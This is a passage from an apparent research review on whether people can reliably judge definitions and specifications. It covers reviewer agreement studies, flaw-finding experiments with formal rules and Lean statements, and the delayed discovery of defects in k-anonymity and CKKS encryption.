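Using more judges would make the result more reliable, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that they all make. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications and used a standard formula to estimate how many reviewers' scores a funder must average to get a reliable one. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one judge and take 0.25, near the middle of the range, by the same formula we would need nine judges to reach the usual threshold of 0.75.

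### Fifty rounds of objection and repair

Drucker and Mahowald also ran the process for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Their rated accuracy levelled off after two rounds, and the share of counterexamples rated as valid fell from 48% to 9%.

These ratings came from the model, which accepts nearly twice as many counterexamples as people do. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found similar leniency in another model. Of the model-written objections that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower out of 1, that model rated 29% at 0.9 or higher. So the shares of counterexamples that people would judge valid are probably lower than 48% and 9%.

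The accuracy result is probably more trustworthy. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models treat length as a sign of quality, which would help explain why the definitions got longer. If the judge had the same bias, it should have rated the later definitions too highly. It rated them no better than those from the second round, so they probably hadn't improved much.

Valid counterexamples may have become rarer because the definitions became harder to attack. When a definition lists a dozen exceptions, the critic has to find a case that none of them covers. If accuracy stayed the same while valid counterexamples became rarer, the critic most likely got worse at finding the remaining flaws, rather than having few left to find.

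Many of the repairs just added another exception to the list, and others undid earlier work. Drucker and Mahowald broke the definitions into component ideas and tracked these through six runs for each concept. In the definitions of an expert, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, came and went about four times per run. The definitions of forgiving were steadier, and nearly every run included the idea of giving up resentment.

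They suggest several reasons for the difference between concepts. Some concepts may be harder to define than others. If a definition changes a lot from round to round, a counterexample to one version may not apply to the next. And philosophers have written so much about lying, consent and knowledge that a model can produce a decent definition from its training data.

A person who judged every counterexample correctly could still approve a series of repairs that led back to the original definition. To notice this, she would need to remember the reason for each clause or compare the latest definition with much earlier ones. People working through the same 50 rounds might have done better than the models, but Drucker and Mahowald didn't test this.

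### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

People who have studied utilitarianism for years still disagree about whether it is true. Utilitarians hold, roughly, that we should do whatever leads to the most well-being overall. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, think that people can agree more easily about particular arguments than about conclusions such as whether utilitarianism is true. Suppose Alice says she is defending utilitarianism only for cases where the amount of well-being at stake is finite, and Bob objects that it fails in infinite cases. Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can see this whether or not they are utilitarians.

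They add that arguments are easier to judge when the surrounding debate is spelled out, and that judging particular qualities of an argument separately sometimes helps. Part of their evidence is that although philosophers have settled few of their big debates, both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected texts that each defend a position, along with critiques of each text, and had experts rate the critiques. The collection, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), covers topics including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. By August 2026 it contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

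Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying centrality by strength gives a measure of how far the critique refutes the whole position, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes about a quarter of it. The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality.

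One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word does appear there, but the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and we could accept it while thinking that Bertie should stay single. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise is partly a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so are her beliefs about what people ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

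The two critiques look alike, and a careless reader could easily accept the bad one. Claude Opus 4, an older model, gave the bad one 0.9. The raters almost unanimously told the two apart, and people can do this without being able to come up with either the argument or the objection themselves.

A rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes when the position and critique are short. If each counterexample to a definition takes as long to assess, a reviewer will need between 1 hour 40 minutes and 5 hours for 20 of them.

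To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. They first worked without seeing each other's scores, then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings. The meetings took 7 to 8 hours in total, or about nine minutes per critique. Their instructions were to change a score only in response to a reason, not just because others disagreed.

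They measured differences with a weighted average across the scores, with the overall score counting for half. On average, raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion, depending on the rater, and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which is what Cooper and colleagues' thesis predicts.

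One of the three large disagreements that remained was about a position that in effect defines freedom. It holds that only active interference by other people can make someone unfree, so a lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom. A critique of this position compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, and the critic finds it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

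The raters all understood this counterexample to a definition of a contested concept, but they still couldn't agree on how much it weakened the definition. Cooper and colleagues say the disagreement was about how compelling the example felt. It is one case out of 52, but it is closer to a reviewer's work than most of the others.

### Why the raters agreed more about arguments

Part of the difference may come from how the two projects measured agreement. Raters whose scores differ little on average can't always tell good items from bad ones. Suppose two raters score 100 critiques and both give 90 of them 0. One rater gives five of the remaining ten a 1 and the other five a 0, and the second rater does the reverse. Their scores differ by only 0.1 on average, but they don't agree on a single good critique, and their kappa is slightly below zero. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that the two kinds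 of measure can diverge like this when the items vary little in quality.

A correlation is a fairer comparison. According to Epoch AI, which publishes LMCA results, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85, because the human ratings contain errors. If those errors are random, a second set of equally good ratings would correlate with the first at about 0.72, the square of 0.85.

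The raters of counterexamples could only answer yes or no, which discards information. If two people's scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.72, and each person turns the better half of their scores into "yes", their kappa will be about 0.51. That is still higher than 0.38, the best result for any pair in *The Counterexample Game*, so the gap is probably real, but smaller than comparing 0.72 with 0.38 suggests.

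The choice of critiques probably helped too. Most of the model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, and nearly all of the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote are strong. The raters didn't see who had written each critique, but they could often guess.

Their rubric also settles some questions that people might answer differently. If a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly use the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. If an obvious small change would save the position, the critique loses some credit. Under the first rule, the objection about rural neighbours would fail, since two miles can plausibly count as close. Raters who follow the rule will agree partly because they share a convention. A company could adopt one too, though it would have to choose whether doubtful cases count for or against a definition.

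Even with detailed rules, raters often couldn't tell whether a critique made a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to resolve these disagreements and compared only the product of the two scores, for the strength of the attack and the importance of the claim. This counts somewhat against their idea that judging particular qualities separately makes the task easier. Hesselberg and colleagues also expect only modest gains from clearer criteria and more structured reviews of grant applications. They found that stable differences between reviewers, such as general harshness, explained 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and that most of the variation depended on the particular application.

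When people judge definitions, context may matter more than the rubric. Cooper and colleagues trace many of their hardest disagreements to positions that left too much unsaid. For example, one position compares choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child to deafening a newborn. According to the critique, choosing the embryo harms nobody, because the child would otherwise not have existed. Raters disagreed about whether to count the well-known objections to that reply, which neither text mentions. An 11-word definition of a game leaves even more unsaid, including what the definition is for. A judge who imagines it is for a dictionary may accept the make-believe case, while one who imagines it is for a gambling law may dismiss it.

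Discussion made the raters agree more, but agreement within one group can be misleading. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and divided them into four panels that drew on the same 25 grant applications. The table gives agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

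| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Agreement increased within each panel but decreased between panels. In one panel, three reviewers each gave an application a 4 on a scale where 1 is best. All three changed their scores to 5 after the chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. They had learned how this panel used the scale, but nothing new about the application.

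The comparison between panels is based on few applications, because each panel discussed only the half it liked best and only 12 applications reached two or more panels. But *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites several earlier studies that also found that discussion increased agreement within groups of reviewers but not between separate groups judging the same paper.

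LMCA had only one group, so nobody knows whether a second group would have reached the same final scores. Discussion can't fully explain the raters' agreement, because they were already fairly close before it began. Some of the later improvement may also have come from looking again. Before the meetings, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of LMCA, rechecked most of her scores for the 52 critiques, and her average difference from the group's eventual verdict fell from 0.12 to 0.08. She could see ratings by AI models as she did so, but the team thought these ratings helped much less than the second look.

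The raters also had similar interests and worked on the same project. People with the same training can agree on judgments that outsiders reject, even about famous counterexamples. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most philosophers say she doesn't know the time. They treat cases like this, called Gettier cases, as refuting the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. *Expert or Esoteric?* (Starmans and Friedman, 2020) compared 204 philosophers with 1,581 academics in other fields and 336 laypeople. In some Gettier cases, the other academics and the laypeople said the person did have knowledge.

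The results could mean that philosophers have learned a specialised concept of knowledge. *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, a reply, argues that they show at most that philosophers' reflection is fallible. Either way, a panel of philosophers could agree that a counterexample refutes a definition while most people who use the word would see nothing wrong with it. This matters for a definition of hate speech, which has to work for moderators and users as well as for the experts who approve it.

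### Refuting and ranking with disputed objections

A reviewer can still refute a definition when raters disagree about some of the counterexamples. The definition fails if even one counterexample is sound and serious, so she can ignore the disputed ones if she finds one that everybody accepts. She can also ask the critic for a clearer case of the same fault. For example, someone who doubts that make-believe is a game might accept ring-a-ring-o'-roses, which also has no winner.

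Showing people a flaw works best when the fault lies in the reasoning, as in the argument about Aunt Dahlia, or when the author and the judge already agree about the case. It works less well when every example of the fault is disputed. A critic of the definition of freedom could replace the missing legs with poverty or illness, but a rater who believes that only other people can take away our freedom would reject each example for the same reason.

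Disputed counterexamples are a bigger problem when a reviewer wants to approve a definition, because any of them might reveal a serious defect and she can't ignore them. If she rejects every definition that faces a disputed objection, she may never approve one for a contested concept. If she dismisses objections that only a minority accept, she is relying on the majority being right.

For ranking, the evidence from LMCA is encouraging but indirect. Cooper and colleagues checked how often each rater's first scores put two critiques of the same position in a different order from the group's final scores, giving more weight to mistakes about critiques far apart in quality. The average error was between 0.007 and 0.024, on a scale where reversing a pair scored 0 and 1 would count as an error of 1. They warn that the set is too small for precise conclusions, but the raters seldom made large mistakes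 about which of two objections was better.

Ranking two objections is easier than ranking two definitions, and neither project had people rank definitions. A judge could start by rating the known objections to each definition for strength and centrality. If one definition faced four serious objections and the other only one, she would have some reason to prefer the second, unless the critic had spent more time on the first.

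## Whether people find flaws unaided

In the experiments on counterexamples and critiques, someone had already written the objection, and the raters only had to judge whether it was sound. A reviewer who is given only a definition has to come up with objections herself. Few studies have directly measured how well people do this with definitions. The best evidence comes from robotics and software, where people have to decide whether a set of exact rules guarantees what its author wanted.

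### Rules for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what must be true at which times. The rules governed a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. Blue won by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into any of the red agents, which never moved. Participants saw the starting position and the rules, then chose one of three answers: the rules guarantee a win, no plan can satisfy them, or a plan could satisfy them and still lose.

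Flaws are difficult to find when the rules allow both the intended plan and one that fails. Suppose an agent starts at home and is meant to fetch the flag and return. The rules require it to be at the flag at some time in the first 10 steps, to be at home at some time in the first 20, and never to touch a red agent. The agent is at home at step 0, so it satisfies the second rule before it moves. It could walk to the flag, stay there, and lose without breaking any rule. Someone who pictures the agent fetching the flag and returning will approve the rules, because that plan also satisfies them.

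Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer got another $25. On average they judged 45% of the rules correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given about 33%. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants erred mainly by accepting invalid rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed blue to lose, and the second effect was larger (1.12 standard deviations, against 0.82). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suspect that people looked for one plan that won and stopped when they found it. Finding a winning plan proves very little, because a single losing plan is enough to make the rules invalid.

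Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to explain the low scores. Accuracy didn't differ significantly whether the rules were given as formulas, plain English or decision trees, though people preferred the English. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although the longest had only 49 symbols.

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such notations. Greater familiarity went with higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied a good deal among the 13. This group was also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence would be almost no help in deciding which of their approvals to trust. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice in breaking rules, which auditors and quality testers get, might help more than practice in writing them.

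Siu and four others later tried a different way of teaching the task. In a sequel also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, in which learners work on problems instead of only reading explanations. Accuracy was about 65%, which they still didn't consider high. The sequel used a new game platform, so the improvement from 45% doesn't measure the effect of the teaching.

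People seem to do better when they have to judge only one case. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related notation. These participants were more accurate, though the comparison is loose because they all had some training and chose between two answers instead of three. But the task didn't require them to think of a sequence to test. Even so, they had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with sequences that satisfied it.

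### How far a specification resembles a definition

Engineers call such a set of rules a specification. It divides possible plans into those it allows and those it forbids, much as a definition divides cases. A specification is too broad if it allows a losing plan, and if no plan can satisfy it, it is like a definition that covers nothing. Approving a specification or a definition therefore means making a claim about every possible plan or case.

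The main difference is that everybody in the experiment knew what counted as winning. Each question had one right answer, and a participant who found a losing plan that the rules allowed could be sure the rules were faulty. Someone who thinks of a comedian using a slur may still not know whether a definition of hate speech classifies it wrongly. The participants also had fewer kinds of fault to look for. Rules were valid if every plan they allowed would win, even if they forbade other winning plans, while a definition can be too narrow as well as too broad.

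In other ways the participants had a harder task than a reviewer of definitions. They had just learned the game, while a reviewer has usually used the word for years and can remember many cases. So 45% is a poor estimate of how often people judge definitions correctly. The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over to definitions, since it appeared in plain English as well as in formulas. Siu and colleagues also report similar biases in studies of two other notations.

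### Two experts and a worksheet

Agarwal and colleagues studied contested concepts directly, with far fewer judges. They used o3, an older OpenAI model, to write specifications of "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy" (the empathy people perceive in conversations with AI systems). Each specification is a set of patterns with gaps, along with definitions of what can fill each gap. One pattern, for example, is text that refers to a target group and conveys a hate expression towards it.

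The researchers compared three versions of each specification. The model wrote the first from a single prompt. For the second, several copies of the model wrote a literature report, acted out a discussion among experts, and then drafted and criticised the specification in rounds. The researchers made the third by fitting an earlier paper's account of the concept into the same format. They warn that this version's low scores don't show that the earlier work is worse, because it wasn't written for this format.

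One expert judged all three versions for hate-based rhetoric, and another judged all three for digital empathy. Both used a worksheet that ended in scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| Attribute | Rhetoric: several agents | Rhetoric: one prompt | Rhetoric: earlier paper | Empathy: several agents | Empathy: one prompt | Empathy: earlier paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
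| Operationalizability | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Granularity (fine distinctions) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Provenance (traceable decisions, real sources) | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Salience (relevance to users' needs) | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The last three scores are for the records of how each version came about, and the single-prompt method doesn't produce those records. Four of the six specifications got the lowest possible score for clarity. These include both versions that several agents wrote, even though one of the agents had scored the drafts on the same worksheet and sent them back for improvement.

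The experts found real faults without anyone pointing to them:

- One specification defined a target group by characteristics such as race, nationality and religion. Its list of possible groups then left out some of those characteristics and added migration status, which the definition didn't mention.
- It defined the category "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity, which is circular.
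- Non-binary people appeared under both "gender" and "gender identity", with no rule for telling the two categories apart.
- One definition of emotional support was a search pattern for "here for you", "listen" or "understand". That pattern would also match "I don't understand the question".
- A list of traits that hateful text attributes to a group included low intelligence and criminality but nothing about physical inferiority.

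A careful reader can find the first three by comparing one part of the document with another. The search pattern looks suspicious immediately. Only the last fault requires the reader to think of something that isn't on the page, and certification depends most on catching faults of that kind. Internal inconsistency may be the main weakness of the AI-written specifications, as Agarwal and colleagues say, but it is also the one that two people reading closely would be most likely to notice.

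We don't know what the experts missed, because the researchers planted no faults and each concept had only one judge, which left no second set of verdicts to compare. Both experts were co-authors, although they didn't help produce the specifications or do the later analysis. The researchers labelled sample texts with each version to see how well one version's labels predicted another's, but they didn't test whether any version made the labels better, which might have shown which faults mattered. The worksheet's completeness score comes closest to certifying, since it rates how much confidence the records gave that nothing was missing. All four scores were 4 out of 5, but the researchers had no way to test whether that confidence was justified.

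The study also cannot show whether judging a specification took less time than producing one. Each expert spent 15 hours on three versions and their records, or roughly five hours a version if the time divided evenly. There is no matching figure for how long an expert takes to write a specification of the same quality from scratch.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Expert reviewers of software specifications have missed a fault of this kind. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong".

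Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. The correct result is 2, 3, which meets both demands, but so do 2 alone and an empty list. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore satisfy the specification. The only missing requirement is that every element found in both lists must appear in the result.

Almost anyone can see the fault once somebody mentions the empty list. The reviewers had probably checked that correct results met the specification but not whether incorrect ones did too, which is the same mistake as approving the capture-the-flag rules after finding one winning plan. An automated check exposed the fault by altering correct results and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. Across the evaluation, such checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. These five are only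 the known misses, so they don't show how often experts overlook faults.

Lahiri also reports a study of 15 professional developers who judged whether AI-written code did what it should. They were right 40% of the time on their own and 84% of the time when a tool chose test cases for them to approve or reject. The tool picked cases on which different versions of the program gave different results, and the developers decided for themselves which results were right. Choosing the cases seems to have been a large part of the difficulty, at least for these developers.

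### Errors in reviewed mathematics

Mathematicians have begun to write definitions and theorems in Lean, a formal language with software that checks proofs. The software confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but it can't check whether the definitions in the statement mean what people intended, so somebody has to read them, and there can be many. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) counts 218 definitions in twelve files that introduced their own terms instead of relying on a shared library, and forty of them belong to a single statement.

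*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually good test of expert review. Over ten months, the team wrote the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They then reviewed every statement in depth, looking for missing assumptions, mishandled special cases and misreadings of the paper. After that, they ran AI models over each file three times and checked the reported problems themselves. This revealed the team's mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%). The count covers whole statements, including any definitions they rely on, and doesn't list faulty definitions separately. It also excludes faults the team's own review had already caught, so it shows how many faulty statements remained but not what share of the faults people found.

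In another seven cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption that the theorem needed. For example, one theorem gives a multiple of log ℓ as the upper limit for a certain positive number, where ℓ is a whole number. This is impossible when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0. Browning and colleagues describe nearly all these slips as trivial, and an expert reader would supply the missing assumption without noticing. That habit helps people read mathematics but makes them more likely to miss errors when checking it. It could also lead a human reviewer to miss a gap in a definition of hate speech that a model applying the definition literally would encounter.

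*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives examples in which the definition itself was wrong. It describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements. People with relevant expertise must review every contribution, yet contributors have had to fix 291 unfaithful statements. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1, but it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, this polynomial also has coefficients for x³, x⁴ and so on, all of them 0, and 0 is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. The fix was to consider only powers up to the highest one in the polynomial.

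Reviewers of formal statements also disagree with one another. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether an AI system's Lean versions of 59 textbook statements kept the original meaning. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the statements. As with the raters of counterexamples, this disagreement implies errors, with an average error rate of at least about 12% in the least consistent pair. Some of the disagreement was about conventions, including one case about whether a statement had to spell out a property that the Lean code already guaranteed.

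People sometimes find flaws that AI systems miss. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an effort to write part of statistical learning theory in Lean. Three false statements survived several rounds of an AI system checking its own work, and a person then exposed them by constructing counterexamples. The system had repeatedly failed to prove the statements, which gave that person a clue. A reviewer would not get such a clue from a faulty definition of hate speech, because it produces no failed proofs.

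### What an approval is worth

Participants in the capture-the-flag study did better on valid rules than on faulty ones, largely because they said yes too often. Suppose half of all definitions are sound, and a reviewer approves 80% of the sound ones and 70% of the defective ones. Out of 100 definitions, she approves 40 sound ones and 35 defective ones, so her approval raises the chance that a definition is sound from 50% to only 53%. Approval from a second reviewer, who also approves 80% of the sound ones but only 10% of the defective ones, raises it to 89%. A test with only sound definitions would not show the difference between them.

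The first reviewer may still be useful for refuting definitions. If she reports that a definition of race is circular, anyone can confirm it by reading the definition, even if she has missed many other faults. Formal tools show the same imbalance in an extreme form. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that its software was right 88% to 96% of the time when it flagged a Lean statement as unfaithful, but missed more than nine in ten unfaithful statements.

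These studies don't support the idea that refuting is easy for someone working alone. In capture the flag, a single losing plan was enough to refute the rules, but participants mostly failed to find one. The expert who labelled the list specification "strong" could have refuted it by thinking of an empty list. In these examples, refuting took little skill only after someone or something had supplied the counterexample.

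Siu and colleagues propose to counter the bias by showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply say yes. This makes certifying more like ranking. But showing the candidates side by side may not be enough. In a 2026 study, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested pick, a tool that helps people choose among formal expressions such as search patterns and access rules. People did significantly better with it than when they just saw the candidates. The tool also helped them notice when none of the candidates was right, which matters because the best of three definitions may still have a serious defect.

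## How long defects in accepted definitions stayed hidden

The reviewers in these experiments had minutes or hours. A published definition can have thousands of readers over many years, and some of them will try to use it, extend it or break it. In five cases from computer science and philosophy, we can date both the definition and the publication of a defect. We call the time between the two the detection delay. In most of these cases, the delay depends on which publication we take as the start.

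### k-anonymity

In the 1990s the agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees released the medical records of about 135,000 employees and their families. It had removed the names and believed the records were anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Both the list and the records gave each person's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six voters had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld, counting Weld himself. Three of the six were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

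Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, offered a definition meant to prevent this. She called the attributes that an outsider could match with other data, such as postcode, birth date and sex, "quasi-identifiers". A table is k-anonymous if every combination of these values in it appears in at least k rows. Anyone looking for a particular person in a 4-anonymous table is left with at least four rows to choose from. Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati had first proposed the idea in 1998. It was simple, it addressed an attack that had worked, and computer scientists soon found efficient ways to make tables k-anonymous.

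In 2006 Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, asked whether the increasingly popular definition really guaranteed privacy. Part of their example is a 4-anonymous table of hospital patients:

| Postcode | Age | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1485x | 40 or over | Cancer |
| 1485x | 40 or over | Heart disease |
| 1485x | 40 or over | Viral infection |
| 1485x | 40 or over | Viral infection |
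| 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 130xx | 30–39 | Cancer |

Alice saw an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in postcode 13053. His record must be one of the last four. She can't tell which one is his, but all four patients have cancer, so she knows that Bob does too.

Such groups needn't be rare. Suppose a table has 60,000 rows in groups of five, and each patient has one of three equally common conditions. The chance that the other four patients in a group have the same condition as the first is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups will then reveal the condition of everyone in them, about 740 people in all.

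A reader could have found the defect from an example in Sweeney's own paper. Her 2-anonymous table has five groups, and in two of them every patient has the same problem (hypertension in one, chest pain in the other). She then describes three attacks on k-anonymous tables, which exploit the order of the rows or the release of several related tables, but she doesn't mention the attack that these two groups allow.

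In her defence, Sweeney had set out to protect people's identities, and Alice never finds out which row is Bob's. Sweeney also warned that other attacks might exist. The definition arguably did what she promised and became defective when people started treating it as a definition of privacy.

The detection delay is four years counting from Sweeney's 2002 paper and eight counting from 1998. But the problem had already been discussed in print in 1999, three years before Sweeney's paper. In a longer journal version of their paper, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call the defect "a known problem" and credit Øhrn and Ohno-Machado's *Using Boolean reasoning to anonymize databases* (1999), which a colleague had brought to their attention.

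The proposed repair, ℓ-diversity, requires a good mix of conditions in every group. It soon proved defective too. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007), whose authors included three of the four people behind ℓ-diversity, pointed out that it guards against only one kind of outside knowledge, namely that a particular person doesn't have a particular condition. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 2/5 chance that Charlie has flu. If she learns that Hannah, a patient in a different group, recently had a flu shot and Charlie didn't, her estimate rises to 10/19.

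The assumption that k-anonymity protects data if every attribute is treated as part of the quasi-identifier lasted much longer. Defenders could answer Alice's attack this way, by including the medical condition in the quasi-identifier. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, says that nobody had directly challenged this answer before. He showed that when software hides as little as possible, its choice of what to hide can reveal information. Suppose a table records whether each of four people is old and whether each is rich, and the software makes it 2-anonymous by hiding only the wealth of the two old people. If both or neither had been rich, their rows would already have matched and the software would have had no need to hide anything. So exactly one of them is rich. Cohen proved, 24 years after the definition first appeared, that attacks based on this idea can recover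 large parts of the hidden data.

Researchers accepted the original defect quickly, and *A-COMPASS* (2026) presents it as standard background, but many officials and companies kept using k-anonymity. According to Cohen, it is still widely used, and its defenders dismissed earlier attacks on the grounds that experts had carried them out or that the data hadn't been anonymised properly. He therefore also attacked a 5-anonymous set of student records that experts had prepared under US privacy law. He used LinkedIn to identify three students and showed that thousands more might be vulnerable.

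### The standard definition of secure encryption

The standard definition of secure encryption goes back to work that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in 1984. It describes a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and guesses which it is. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers usually call this standard IND-CPA, short for "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack".

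Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. Hospitals could, for example, send encrypted patient records to a cloud service and get back an encrypted average. An attacker might later see the decrypted average, which the security game doesn't allow for. Cryptographers reasonably left this out, because an attacker who chose the data and knows the calculation can already work out the result.

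In 2017 Jung Hee Cheon and three colleagues presented a much faster scheme, now known as CKKS after their initials. Lattice-based schemes like this one add a small random error to each message as they encrypt it. Exact schemes remove the error during decryption, which takes considerable computation. CKKS leaves it in, because many calculations on real data are approximate anyway. Cheon and his colleagues proved that CKKS met the standard definition, and all the major software libraries for homomorphic encryption adopted it.

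Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, studied how the approximation affects security. An attacker can work out the exact result and subtract it from the decrypted one to get the error, which helps reveal the key.

In a much simplified version, suppose the secret key is 5 and the message is 100. The sender picks a random number, 7, and an error, 2, and sends 7 together with 7 × 5 + 100 + 2 = 137. The person with the key subtracts 35 and gets 102, which is close enough to 100. But anyone who sees 7, 137 and 102 can calculate the key, (137 − 102)/7 = 5. If decryption had returned exactly 100, the attacker would have known only that seven times the key is roughly 37. Here that is enough to guess the key, but real keys consist of thousands of numbers, and the small uncertainty makes them infeasible to find.

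Li and Micciancio ran their attack against the main libraries, 100 times for each setting. With typical settings it nearly always recovered the key, and each run took between a few seconds and a minute. The proof that CKKS met the definition was sound, but the definition was too weak for an approximate scheme.

Their discovery came about 36 years after the definition and three years after CKKS. The three-year figure is more informative, because for most of the 36 years no approximate scheme of this kind existed to reveal the defect. The two definitions of "prime" likewise agreed until mathematicians looked beyond the whole numbers.

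Agreement about the attack took weeks, and anyone who doubted it could run it rather than rely on intuition. Li and Micciancio told the developers about it in October 2020, and the developers quickly confirmed that it worked. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, one library released a fix before Li and Micciancio's paper was public. By 21 December, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) were discussing which applications the attack affected and how the libraries were responding, in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*.

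Li and Micciancio also proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker sees decrypted results too. They showed that even under this definition, for any number k, some approximate schemes are secure if the attacker sees k results but completely insecure at k + 1. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues later treated the new definition as the right target and worked on ways to meet it.

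Li and Micciancio proved that the old and new definitions were equivalent for exact schemes, and OpenFHE told users that the old one was still safe for such schemes. In January 2024 two groups challenged this within a day of each other. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024) described an attack on a simple exact scheme that extends to several widely used ones. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) explained that the proof had assumed a negligible chance of incorrect decryption, while almost all competitive implementations allow a noticeable chance in order to run faster. Cheon had co-designed CKKS, so he had an obvious interest in whether rival schemes were any safer.

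Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) argue in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping* that the new definition is too weak for some applications, and they propose a stronger one.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition of causation

Lawyers often say that one event caused another if the second wouldn't have happened but for the first. In a well-known counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw causes the bottle to break, but the bottle would have broken without it, because Billy's rock is right behind.

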